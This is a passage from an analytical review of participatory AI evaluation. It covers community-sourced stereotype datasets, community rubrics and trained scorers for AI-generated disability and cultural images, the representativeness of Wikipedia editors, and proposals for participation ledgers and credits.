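*SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025) is broader but much shorter. Its 43 contributors, native and fluent speakers of 16 languages, wrote down stereotypes they knew from places where they had lived. The work began with 20 members of a large collaborative project to build an open language model, and others joined after a later call. All 43 became co-authors, so they were researchers with local knowledge who did not necessarily belong to the groups they wrote about.

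The writers translated each stereotype into English and then into the other languages. Speakers of each language marked whether people in the regions they knew would recognise it. "Kids are pure at heart" started in Hindi and was familiar in more than 30 regions. The final dataset has 304 stereotypes from 37 regions and 443 contrasting statements.

SHADES scores the words that differ between two sentences, whereas WinoQueer scores the words they share. If a model gives "girls" 1.5 times the probability of "boys" after "nail polish is for", the SHADES score is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The highest average that Mitchell and colleagues report in their comparison of gender stereotypes is similar, at 0.43 for the largest Qwen2 model on Chinese sentences about women. The lowest is −0.11, for a Llama 3 model on Chinese sentences about men, where the model gave the contrasting words a slightly higher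 probability on average.

They also asked five chat models whether they agreed with the stereotypes. The models gave no meaningful answers in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi or Marathi, so the entries in those languages could not yet be used to measure bias. Some statements are also hard to score in any language. "Thinness is regarded as a beauty standard" describes a real norm, so a model that assigns it a high probability may be accurate rather than biased.

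A scoring method can also reduce a dataset's coverage. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) reuses SHADES, but its scoring method requires sentences in which one group name can replace another without other changes. "Working women can't be good mothers" doesn't qualify because "mothers" would also have to change. Only 194 of the 304 English stereotypes and 158 of the Chinese ones qualify.

### Measuring overlap in both directions

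Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, compared six datasets using one measure of uniqueness. They turned each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treated it as unique if no entry in the other five datasets was close enough to it. They set the threshold for closeness using 256 pairs of entries that four people had labelled as related or distinct.

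| Dataset | Who supplied the entries | Unique entries | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACES | 83 participants, mostly Latin American | 1,650 | 29.7% |
| HESEIA | Participants in Latin American schools | 13,134 | 27.8% |
| SeeGULL | Language models, with human checks | 6,716 | 19.6% |
| BBQ | Researchers | 11,452 | 15.4% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Crowdworkers | 321 | 14.3% |
| SHADES | 43 speakers of 16 languages | 79 | 10.9% |

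LACES ranks first and SHADES last both by the published share and by the number of unique entries divided by the size of the dataset, although the two figures differ for most rows.

Two participatory datasets lead the table and a third comes last, so local contributors don't guarantee new entries. SHADES may score low because it kept stereotypes that work across many languages, and those are more likely to appear in other datasets. The measure also doesn't count its translations, though they could show whether a model that behaves well in English does worse in Polish.

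LACES's high share is partly due to looser criteria. Participants suggested anything they associated with a nationality, and the largest topic was food, with 792 of 4,789 entries. Another 609 were about geography and landmarks, and only 338 were negative traits. Piscola, a Chilean drink, probably has no match in CrowS-Pairs, but omitting it doesn't weaken a test of harmful stereotypes.

A high share of unique entries is therefore weak evidence of coverage. The share of an independent list that a dataset also contains is more informative. If SPICE also contained 22 of the 33 earlier stereotypes about Indian states, that would suggest it covers roughly two thirds of such stereotypes. The estimate would probably be too high, because famous stereotypes end up on every list and SPICE's participants saw examples from earlier work. Dev and colleagues report how many stereotypes SPICE added, but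 not how many of the 33 it missed.

Ivetta and colleagues found that many of BBQ's concepts also appear in HESEIA, but fewer than half as many of HESEIA's appear in BBQ. However, HESEIA's participants may also have added many concepts that nobody needs to test.

### Newer models on old and new lists

If new entries matter, models that pass the older tests should fail on some of the new entries. Ivetta and colleagues asked newer models which country they associated with an attribute. The correct answer was "unknown." A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the model always chose the stereotyped answer.

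| Dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADES | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| SeeGULL | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| LACES | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

The newer models have nearly stopped giving stereotyped answers on SHADES and CrowS-Pairs, but not on LACES. Ivetta and colleagues take this as a sign that methods for reducing bias work poorly on regional stereotypes. Another possible explanation is that LACES includes accurate associations. A model that associates piscola with Chile is right, but this scoring would count its answer as biased. Running the test on the 338 negative traits alone would show how much of the gap remains.

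Evidence from Africa is less open to this objection. For *SAFARI*, Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026) interviewed 410 people by telephone in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, in their preferred languages. They collected 3,534 stereotypes, over half of them about ethnic groups. The Swahili part shares only four identity terms with a multilingual version of SeeGULL and adds 168.

Verma and colleagues used the same kind of inference test as SPICE. On Kenyan stereotypes in English, Gemini 3 Pro drew the stereotyped inference 36 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22 percent for GPT-5.1. Older models from the same three companies scored between 19 and 24 percent, so the newer ones were no better. These results strongly suggest that the interviews produced stereotypes worth testing, although Verma and colleagues did not run the same models on an older list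 for comparison.

### New entries per hour of work

Ivetta and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison because they apply one measure to every dataset and give the hours of human work for three. They stress that LACES took about 300 hours and HESEIA about 8,535. They credit their method, in which each participant saw and built on what others had just added. But early hours are usually the most productive, since later participants increasingly repeat what others have said, so HESEIA's size also puts it at a disadvantage.

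SeeGULL took about 1,155 hours of human checking. LACES produced about 5.5 unique entries per hour of human work, HESEIA 1.5 and SeeGULL 5.8. By this rough count, an hour spent checking a language model's suggestions produced at least as many new entries as an hour of community members' time. The count leaves out the work of generating SeeGULL's suggestions and organising LACES's workshops, and it gives all entries, from a Chilean drink to an ethnic slur, the same weight.

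SPICE's lead over the earlier resources may also partly reflect the effort it concentrated on one country. SeeGULL covered 178 countries, while SPICE used up to 330 hours of its participants' time on India alone. A model-based project with the same focus might have found many of the extra stereotypes about Indian states. Without a community survey, *StereoTales* (2026) identified 1,580 associations in stories that 23 models wrote in 10 languages, though its raters were all in the UK.

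The GPT-3.5 experiment was better controlled because both versions of WinoQueer started from the same community survey answers. But it compared two ways of reading those answers, so it did not test whether outsiders could have produced the list without them.

Researchers could test directly whether participation improves coverage by giving Indian residents, outside experts and a team using a language model 100 hours each to list stereotypes about the same 17 states. Other residents would then judge the shuffled entries without knowing who had supplied them. Participation would have improved coverage if the residents who made the first list found more stereotypes that the judges recognised and both other teams missed.

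Judges drawn only from the group being described could reject some of the most harmful entries. LACES's participants rated how well known each association was in their region, on a scale from 1 to 5. For their own nationality, positive associations averaged 4.27 and negative ones 3.51. For other nationalities, the averages were nearly equal, at 3.53 and 3.43. People may hear fewer insults about their own country at home, or may be reluctant to admit that they know them. The panel should therefore also include people from neighbouring states who have heard what others say.

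## Community criteria for judging AI-generated images

A stereotype test can check a model against a list, but an AI-generated picture of a blind student has no reference answer, so whoever judges it needs criteria for a good picture. Automated measures mostly score how well a picture matches its prompt or how attractive people are likely to find it, and neither covers what people with disabilities often object to. In *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, Mack (2024) held focus groups with 25 people with disabilities and found that image generators kept repeating reductive stereotypes.

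Communities helped set the criteria in two studies involving Microsoft researchers. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, turned people's comments into checklists, or rubrics. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes models trained to predict how a community's chosen representative would rate a picture.

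### When both pictures are accurate

*Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from the project that laid the groundwork for the scorers. A US organisation for people with dwarfism had a photograph of entertainers with dwarfism on a stage, and its representative re-cropped it to include the audience, who were members of the community. Both versions are accurate, but the original crop could remind viewers of how others have exploited people with dwarfism for entertainment, while the wider one shows a community enjoying itself.

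People don't always want the more flattering picture. The same representative described "separation staring", when people of average height stare at someone with dwarfism. When asked whether AI pictures should show a future without it, the representative liked the idea but wanted some pictures to include the staring because it was true to life.

A good depiction can also outweigh a factual error. The representative of a Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments would give a high rating to a respectful picture of a student using a braille device in an inclusive Kenyan classroom, even if the device was slightly wrong.

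*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between thin and thick description. A thin description of a wink records that one eye closed, and a thick one explains what the wink meant. After workshops with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, the researchers concluded that tests of visible accuracy are thin and that evaluators need both thin and thick evaluations.

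### Six objects and 48 yes/no items

Johnson and colleagues worked with ten blind and low-vision people in the UK, eight people from Kerala and nine from Tamil Nadu. The team chose these communities because some of its members belonged to them, and those members picked two objects for each community.

| Community | Objects |
|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision people in the UK | Guide cane; braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing braille |
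| Kerala | Kasavu saree, off-white with a gold border; Chundan Vallam, a racing "snake boat" |
| Tamil Nadu | Pallanguzhi, a board game with pits and shells; Mridangam, a two-headed drum |

In online sessions lasting 45 minutes to two hours, participants reviewed up to 16 pictures of an object, most or all of them AI-generated. They said whether each picture was fit to show the public, and why. Then they listed what a picture of the object must get right. Blind participants brought a sighted friend or relative and listened to a description of each picture, so they could object only to details that the description or their companion mentioned.

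The researchers sorted the comments into visible features and the reasons behind them, then wrote 48 yes/no items across the six rubrics. One item for the guide cane is "No wooden walking sticks", because participants associated wooden sticks with sighted people. The drum must have a black disc in the middle of each head, which gives the drum its tone.

A picture passes only if it meets every item, so longer rubrics are harder to pass. If a picture had a 90 percent chance of meeting each item independently, it would pass the seven-item cane rubric 48 percent of the time and the ten-item boat rubric 35 percent. Pass rates therefore can't show whether models draw canes better than boats.

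### What the rubrics left out

Participants disagreed about whether a guide cane should have red tape, so the researchers wrote no item about it, although they had learned in the sessions that a red band often signals that the user is deafblind. A picture can therefore pass even if the cane gives the wrong impression of its user.

The braille notetaker shows how a rubric can omit a preference that people share. Real devices have either a standard QWERTY keyboard or a braille one. Blind participants consistently preferred pictures with a braille keyboard, which emphasises touch and supports their campaign for public spending on accessible technology. Johnson and colleagues use this as an example of what participation adds to accuracy. But their rubric accepts "a qwerty keyboard, or a braille keyboard", so the preference does not affect the score.

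The rubric for Kerala's snake boat may have the bow and stern reversed. These boats have a high stern and a low, tapering bow, and the crew face forwards as they paddle, but the rubric requires a pointed stern and a crew that faces it. Johnson and colleagues attribute the pointed stern to participants, so it is unclear who mixed up the terms. Participants could have caught the mistake by checking the final wording against a photograph, but Johnson and colleagues describe no such check.

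### Rubrics from people and from GPT-4o

The researchers tested whether the rubrics reflected participants' views by applying them to the 84 pictures from the sessions. The published percentages imply that the rubrics matched the majority's verdict on 71 pictures, or 85 percent. Rejecting every picture would have matched it on 60, or 71 percent, because participants disliked most of them. The drum rubric did reject every picture, so its 88 percent agreement is not evidence that it can recognise a good one.

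The researchers also wrote the rubrics from comments on these same pictures, which they acknowledge makes agreement easier. But participants disagreed with each other on a third of the pictures, so no rubric could have matched everyone.

Johnson and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write a rubric for each object.

| Object | GPT-4o's rubric | What participants said |
|---|---|---|
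| Braille notetaker | Must have a screen or display for visual feedback | Must not look like a laptop with a screen |
| Guide cane | Must have a red band near the bottom | Disagreed about red tape |
| Mridangam | Does not mention the black discs | Both heads must have one |
| Kasavu saree | White or cream with a gold border, in cotton or silk | Nearly the same, but only cotton |

GPT-4o wrote good rubrics for the saree and poor ones for the notetaker, which suggests that communities add most where a model has the least knowledge. But Johnson and community members on the research team compared the two sets of rubrics by reading them, without scores, and some of these people had helped to write one set. They could have applied GPT-4o's rubrics to the 84 pictures and counted how often the results matched the participants' verdicts.

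GPT-4o also had only one attempt at each rubric, and a late-2026 model might avoid its mistakes about braille. Johnson and colleagues suggest that members could first check a model-written rubric, and that researchers could hold longer sessions only if the rubric is badly wrong. This would save time but might miss preferences such as the one for braille keyboards, because a member who finds no factual error may see nothing to change.

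### An automated judge that loses to rejecting everything

Next, the researchers tested whether a model could apply the community's rubrics. They generated 50 new pictures of each object with five image generators. The researcher who had led the sessions on an object scored its pictures by hand, and GPT-4o scored them separately.

| Object | Pictures the researcher accepted | Agreement with GPT-4o | Agreement if one rejected every picture |
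|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o agreed with the researcher on 78 to 88 percent of images, but a rule that rejects every image would have done at least as well for every object except the guide cane. The researcher had rejected about three quarters of the notetaker images that GPT-4o accepted.

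GPT-4o was good at judging obvious features, such as whether a cane had white sections (98 percent agreement), but bad at judging whether the dots on a notetaker formed valid braille (39 percent). The researcher found valid braille in 10 percent of the pictures, and GPT-4o in 66 percent. A sighted viewer may not notice invalid braille, but a blind reader could not use the device. Other items are almost impossible to judge from a picture, such as the rule that the drum's body must be jackwood.

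People also had trouble with the wording. A second researcher, who had not attended the sessions, agreed with the first on only 64 percent of the guide cane pictures, well below GPT-4o's 84 percent. One item for the saree bans "heavy embellishments". Participants meant extra decoration on the body of the saree and accepted patterns woven into the border. The first researcher remembered this distinction, but the rubric did not include it, so the second researcher thought the item banned all decoration. The two agreed on that item for only 58 percent of the pictures. A newer model might recognise braille more reliably, but the rubric would still not define "heavy".

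One advantage of rubrics is that they show what went wrong, which a developer could act on. Most of the drums that OpenAI's GPT Image-1 got wrong had decorative patterns that don't belong, while nearly all the other generators' drums lacked the black discs.

### How a representative's ratings became a scorer

A community scorer doesn't need written criteria. Thieme and colleagues worked with three non-profit organisations: one for people with visual impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya and one for people with dwarfism in the United States. A project lead at each organisation spent three months consulting members and collecting about 400 photographs, each with an explanation of why it was a good depiction.

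The consultation changed what the collections contained. At a workshop in Kenya, visually impaired people from the city worried that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes. The lead later travelled to rural areas, met many blind farmers and added farming as a topic. Nobody had thought of including farming at the start because, the lead said, "we assumed visually impaired people didn't farm".

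The researchers used GPT-4o to turn the photographs and explanations into prompts. For each community, they ran 100 prompts through each of three image generators, and the lead rated the roughly 300 resulting pictures from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

The researchers had first asked the leads to choose the better of two pictures. The choice was hard when, for example, one picture made an adult with a disability look like a child and the other left out the disability. Separate ratings for different qualities didn't work either, because the leads found it difficult to judge the depiction apart from the image quality. A single overall rating let the leads decide what mattered most in each picture.

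Finally, the researchers trained a separate copy of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model that can process images, to predict each lead's ratings.

### How well the scorers predicted new ratings

To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts per community, such as "A blind person cooking". The same leads rated 90 to 120 of the resulting pictures. The table gives Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones).

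| Method | Visual impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LLaVAScore, which rates how well a picture fits its prompt | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without training on the ratings | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

Training on the ratings clearly helped Phi-4. The advantage over LLaVAScore is less certain, because it was not statistically significant for any single community after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03). But the scorers did better than LLaVAScore in all three communities, and combining the *p*-values by Fisher's method gives about 0.02, so they are probably better overall.

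The researchers also measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the two sets of ratings) / (average squared gap if one set were shuffled).

The scorer for visual impairment reached a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance. When the lead rated some of the pictures again six months later, the two sets of ratings had a kappa of 0.54, so even the lead was only moderately consistent. In several cases the lead had become stricter, for instance after noticing a blindfold they had missed the first time. If the later ratings were more careful, the scorer was trained on the less careful ones.

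Only the lead rated the pictures, so the test measures how well a scorer predicts the lead's ratings rather than the community's opinion.

The researchers also tried the scorers as filters that kept only pictures with a predicted rating of 4 or 5. Depending on the community, the filters kept 69 to 90 percent of the pictures the lead considered good and 20 to 50 percent of the bad ones. Untrained Phi-4 kept almost everything. The filters would improve a collection of stock images but still let many bad pictures through.

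The scorers may be least reliable on the most offensive images. To protect the leads, researchers tried to remove such images before the rating began, including sexualised pictures and ones that erased the disability completely. The scorers therefore had few examples of them to learn from, and the researchers warn that they have not validated the scorers for detecting extreme harms.

### One scorer per community, or one for all?

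*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* argues that a single model would merge different communities' standards into one. In the two organisations for people with dwarfism, for example, the Kenyan lead preferred the term "people of short stature" and wanted pictures of members in leadership roles, such as a politician. The American lead preferred "people with dwarfism" and wanted to show ordinary working life. Workshop participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025) similarly warned against a "universal test" of cultural representation.

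These are good reasons to expect separate scorers to work better, but the study did not test this, because its "generic" scorer was Phi-4 without any training on the ratings. A fairer comparison would use one model trained on all three communities' ratings, with each picture labeled by the community it was meant to show. That model would have about three times as much training data, which might help most with visual impairment, where the separate scorer was weakest.

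The two dwarfism organisations used the same 40 test prompts, so researchers could also test each organisation's scorer against the other's ratings. If the American scorer predicted the Kenyan lead's ratings as well as the Kenyan scorer did, accuracy would not require separate scorers. An organisation might still want its own scorer so that it could change its standards without persuading the others.

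### Scores without reasons

The Kenyan lead for people of short stature rated a picture of a person on a stepping stool at a blackboard "bad" because the person looked like a child in uniform and the stool lacked the extra step that stops people from falling. The scorer was trained only on the rating, not these reasons. It might learn to give similar pictures low scores, but a developer who saw the score would not know to fix the stool.

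A rubric could include an item about the stool, but it would miss the person's childlike appearance unless somebody had thought to write an item about that too. The scorer's rating can reflect a general impression that nobody has put into words, but it comes without an explanation. Developers could use a scorer to find doubtful pictures and the leads' comments to work out what is wrong with them.

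Researchers influenced the scorers as well as the rubrics, though less visibly. Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that the structure they provided steered how communities defined a good depiction. They suggested five themes with four subthemes each and about 20 photographs per subtheme, because a balanced collection is easier to use for training and testing. The American organisation chose three themes instead. The researchers also wrote the test prompts. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations* (Bennett, Kane and Harrington, 2025), 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or accessibility needs wrote their own prompts. Having community members do the same for Thieme and colleagues' scorers would have better tested how they handle the pictures people ask for.

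### What each community's standard costs

The payments for the rubrics were small. Participants in the UK received £75 (about $100), and those in India received 500 rupees (about $6) for a two-hour session. At those rates, payments totaled about £750 for the ten UK participants, who produced two rubrics, and 8,500 rupees (about $100) for the 17 Indian participants, who produced four. These sums leave out the researchers' time, which was probably the largest expense. A community could also easily want hundreds of rubrics, since each covers only one object.

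A scorer can rate any picture of its community, but creating one took far more of people's time. Each lead worked three days a week for three months, or about 39 days. At that rate, 100 communities would need about 3,900 days, or roughly 18 years of full-time work, not counting the time of the members they consulted. Training each scorer took less than three and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

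The photograph collections from that work can also help to train image generators. The scorers' accuracy levelled off at around 300 ratings, which would take five hours at one minute each. Nobody has compared these scorers with ones trained on 300 ratings by a member who had not first spent months consulting others. If the latter predicted other members' ratings equally well, skipping the consultation would save months of work. But a lead who had never met the farmers might have marked down a picture of a blind person scattering grain.

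## Who speaks for a community, and who acts on the results

Nobody elected the twelve editors who rewrote Wikibench's definition of "damaging", or the project lead whose ratings stood for the views of visually impaired people in Kenya. Critics doubt that such editors and project leads represent their communities, or that participation changes much while companies can ignore the results.

### Editors, readers and the people in the articles

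Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) reports that 80 percent of editors in the Wikimedia Foundation's 2024 survey were men, 14 percent were women and 5 percent were gender diverse. Respondents could choose more than one category. Among editors in the United States, 3 percent were Black and 3.2 percent Hispanic, compared with 14.2 and 19.5 percent of the population. The foundation's *Community Insights* page lists the next full survey for 2026.

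The figures on location are older. Henner (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, cites a 2018 survey that found that 48.8 percent of editors were in Western Europe, though the balance may have shifted since. KBC's *Wikipedia marks 25 years as Africa's digital knowledge footprint grows* describes a growing African role among nearly 250,000 volunteers, but gives the example of one Nigerian librarian rather than a percentage.

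Readers are mostly men too, but by a smaller margin. *New survey of over 100,000 Wikipedia users* (Bayer, 2024) summarises a study based on 2019 surveys, in which men made up about two thirds of readers on any given day. The people described in articles are another group. About 20 percent of English Wikipedia's biographies are of women, and many of the people with biographies have never edited Wikipedia.

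The results of all these surveys depend on who chooses to answer. Correcting for this raised the estimated share of women among American editors in 2008 from 17.8 to 22.7 percent, a figure that Bayer considers one of the best available. Later studies with better samples reached various estimates, but *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026) concludes that none overturned the finding that editors are mostly men.

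Because of this imbalance, a small group of editors may include no women. A panel of five judged Wikibench's disputed labels. If 14 percent of editors are women, a random panel of that size would include no women 47 percent of the time (0.86⁵). A random group of twelve would include none 16 percent of the time.

Choosing people by gender or race may not fix this. In one of the toxicity experiments, annotators' beliefs affected their ratings but their race did not. For article writing, Wiki Education similarly argues that being female doesn't make someone an expert on feminism, so it recruits students through teachers of the relevant subjects. For a damage label, recently having a well-meant edit reverted may matter more than gender or race.

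### When everyone in the room agrees

Suppose a resident adds to a town's article that the market moved after a flood, which everyone there knows but nobody has published. If five experienced editors all label the edit damaging because it has no source, Wikibench gives it a disagreement score of 0, the same score as an edit that pastes in an insult. The "build consensus" button would therefore never bring it to anyone's attention. One Wikibench participant worried about deference to senior editors, which would make such agreement even more likely.

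Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, argues that Wikipedia's sourcing rules favour published, English-language, Western academic work and so exclude whole systems of knowledge. Collecting more labels from the same editors would not correct this, because the editors would apply the same rules.

The consensus could also reinforce itself. A model trained on these labels would help patrollers remove edits like the ones labeled "damaging." Some of the people who made those edits would leave, so the next group to define "damaging" would again be editors whose work was acceptable under the old definition.

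Some evidence supports parts of this cycle. Henner cites the 2013 research by Halfaker, Geiger and others on how patrolling drove newcomers away. Henner also writes that edits by newcomers from underrepresented groups are reverted faster, but the finding quoted in the essay's footnote is about newcomers in general. New registrations fell from about 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, though chatbots and changes in how people use the internet could explain much of the decline. None of this evidence isolates the effect of editors' labels.

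### Self-government by the people who do the work

Patrollers can reasonably reply that they spend their evenings checking false alarms and have to defend bad reverts on the talk page. A reader who has never patrolled may not realise how much work an unsourced number can cause later. Ostrom's finding about people who write their own rules applies to patrollers as well as to the Dutch editors.

The Wikimedia Foundation's own researchers favour a similar division of labour. Wikimedia Research's *Research Report N° 13* (2025) calls for AI to help with "mundane" tasks such as detecting vandalism, so that editors can concentrate on deliberation and judgement. This is an aim, not evidence that editors judge well. But if editors did not define damage, engineers or hired annotators probably would, and they are no more representative of readers.

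Anyone can also become an editor, and recruitment can change who does. Of the people in Wiki Education's programmes in 2024, 58 percent were women and 14.9 percent were Black. These figures cover people taking its courses, not the smaller number who might go on to patrol.

The case for self-government is strongest when editors are deciding about their own work. If patrollers want a filter that catches more vandalism but raises more false alarms, they will have to check those alarms themselves. The case is weaker for a bot that undoes a newcomer's edit before anyone has looked at it. It is weaker still when the results are used outside Wikipedia, and the Pew Research Center (2026) notes that companies use Wikipedia's text to train language models.

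Patrollers could therefore set the threshold for their own filter, but share control over the test for an automatic bot. An easy first step would be to ask newcomers whose edits were recently reverted to label a sample, then compare their labels with the patrollers'. If the two groups disagreed mainly about unsourced local knowledge, editors could keep their sourcing rule but stop labeling those edits as damage.

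### Benchmarks and existing power

Branford and Kraft object to benchmarks on much broader grounds. They argue that a few well-funded institutions make most of the popular ones. A company whose model comes top gains publicity and trust, so other researchers work on raising the same score, even if they would rather study something else. In their view, the largest companies are best placed to turn the resulting ideas into products. Developers also have little reason to collect data about neglected regions, because it costs money and doesn't raise the score.

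They describe the harms using four forms of oppression identified by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young.

| Young's term | What Branford and Kraft see in benchmarking |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | Many researchers work to improve scores, and large companies collect most of the gains |
| Marginalisation | Work on less widely used languages receives little attention |
| Powerlessness | Researchers and users live with criteria that they cannot change |
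| Cultural imperialism | One group's idea of a good answer passes for a neutral standard |

They attribute most of the harm to the combined effect of ordinary, well-meant decisions, and do not accuse everyone involved of acting badly. But they call the injustice "avoidable" because the largest companies have enough power to change the system.

Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which contained too many questions about men or Western places. They also describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and kept the arrangement secret until it announced its o3 model. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the test. The arrangement was a serious conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that o3's score was false.

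The claim that biased tests lead to biased models has less evidence, because it rests on reasoning about developers' costs rather than a measured change in the data they collected. A good test would be to add questions about a neglected region to a popular benchmark and see whether later models improved more on that region than on similar regions the benchmark still omitted.

### Participation as a remedy, and as cover

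Branford and Kraft want many more people to take part in evaluation, but they worry about participation on a company's terms. On public voting platforms, for instance, people compare two models' answers and companies use the votes to improve their products. The voters cannot change the question or discuss it with each other. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) describes a related criticism, "diversity-washing", in which superficial inclusion hides deeper inequality or bypasses a community's consent.

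Whether participation answers the objection depends on what participants can change. Dutch Wikipedians controlled their quality scale, while Samiksha's data workers apparently had no say in the final scoring criteria. Wikibench's participants controlled the definitions, but not what companies might do with the data.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), the broadest survey, catalogues 131 participatory AI projects but does not count how many recorded what participants decided. It includes only projects that documented some way for participants to influence decisions, which excludes many of the projects most likely to involve participants only for appearance. A project could also meet this requirement without recording any decision that participants made.

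The catalogue is more useful for showing where people take part. Projects could count under several stages.

| Stage | Projects, out of 131 |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

Mushkani classifies 39 of the projects as community-led and only 3 as "co-governance". Half are in North America or Europe, partly because the searches relied mainly on English and German websites.

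*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026), a much smaller study by the same researcher, addresses the question more directly. It examined public documents from four urban planning projects for explicit links between what people contributed and what then changed. Three projects partially documented such links, and the fourth documented none. Four projects are too few to give a general rate, but these had described their participation in unusual detail, so others may well do worse.

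### Volunteering, payment and credit

Only one of the four planning projects stated what it paid participants. Mushkani looked only at the documents, so the others may also have paid people. The projects described in earlier sections rewarded people in several ways, and each affects who takes part.

| Reward | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wiki Labels | Attracts people who want the tool | Favours people with free time |
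| Payment per task | Samiksha | Includes people who can't afford to work for nothing | Rewards speed |
| Fixed payment | Wikibench | Leaves time for discussion | Costs more to organise |
| Authorship | SHADES | Gives lasting public credit | Matters mostly to researchers |

Payment can also make a project less independent than intended. Branford and Kraft cite research suggesting that annotators who depend on the income and work under strict instructions tend to reproduce the client's view of the right answer. Paying people while letting them revise the instructions, as Wikibench did, should reduce that tendency.

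Payment can instead go to the community as a whole. Teleki and colleagues report that the Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform, recently began letting communities charge for their data. A group has more bargaining power than a single contributor, but someone still has to decide who belongs to the group and who spends the money.

None of these arrangements deals well with reuse. A person who writes a good test question might earn 10 rupees for it once, while developers run the question on every new model for years.

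### How the participation ledger would work

Mushkani proposes a "participation ledger", a structured record that would connect people's contributions to later changes, rights and payments. Software could read it and auditors could check it.

Suppose people at a planning workshop notice that an image generator keeps leaving out continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. The ledger records their prompt and explanation, what they consented to, and the payment they were due. They might allow developers to use the prompt for testing but not for training. When the developers fix the problem, they record the change and link it to the complaint. They also add a test, made up of prompts and a rubric, and run it on the versions before and after the fix. They must run the same test on later versions, and the ledger stores each result with the version that produced it.

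The other two parts of the proposal give participants something in return. "Participation credits" build up when a contribution stays useful, for instance when a test catches an old fault that has come back. An organisation can exchange the credits for money under terms it has agreed. "Capability vouchers" let an authorised community representative ask for a function to be paused or restricted, such as the generation of street designs until the wheelchair test passes again.

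The ledger would have settled some questions that the Wikipedia cases leave open. For example, the Basque quality model's test scores from before and after the change to category links are missing, and the ledger would have kept them.

Mushkani checked that sample entries fitted the format but did not run the proposed ledger in a working public service. A permanent record also conflicts with a participant's right to withdraw and could expose someone who had criticised a powerful organisation. Mushkani suggests pseudonyms and restricted access, which would protect people better but make the record harder to audit.

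Credits could also distort what people contribute. If every detected fault earned one credit, someone who wrote twenty versions of the wheelchair test would earn twenty credits when a single fault returned. Mushkani suggests caps and quality checks, but small community groups may not have the staff to apply them.

### Who has to respond to a bad score?

When PatruBOT made too many mistakes, Spanish Wikipedians had an administrator block it. A Kannada speaker who gives a chatbot's answer a low rating has no such power over the company that made the model, and a capability voucher does not bind a company that never agreed to honour it.

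Buyers are in a better position to act on results. Most of the civil society organisations behind Samiksha's pilot already ran health chatbots, so they could switch models without having to persuade the developer to change the current one. Their contracts could also require the supplier to pass a test before each update, for instance on the health experts' rule about home remedies and urgent symptoms. The contract would name who may suspend the chatbot if it fails.

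Governments can act as buyers or as regulators. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but Branford and Kraft think regulators should also provide places where the people affected can debate and contest benchmark results, rather than just call vaguely for monitoring through benchmarks.

The Collective Intelligence Project, one of Samiksha's partners, has a platform called Weval that lets people without technical training, such as doctors or campaigners, write tests for AI models. *Democracy and AI*, the organization's review of 2025, says that Weval's evaluations "influenced model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning" at companies. It says they also gave the governments of India, Taiwan and Sri Lanka independent assessments to use in oversight and purchasing.

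This is the organisation's own account of its success, and it describes the tests in much more detail than their effects. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for political bias. In India, 20 medical professionals reviewed questions about reproductive and maternal health. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, the project found that most models gave generic, irrelevant answers to practical questions, often even when the prompt included local details. The review does not report whether any developer then improved those answers, or name any model that a company changed or any purchase that a government made or cancelled because of a score.

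The claims are plausible, since the Collective Intelligence Project lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Microsoft Research among its partners. But a partnership shows only that a company had access to the results, and the company may not have acted on them. The project's figures can also be imprecise. The review credits Samiksha with more than 25,000 questions, while Bhat and colleagues count 23,785.

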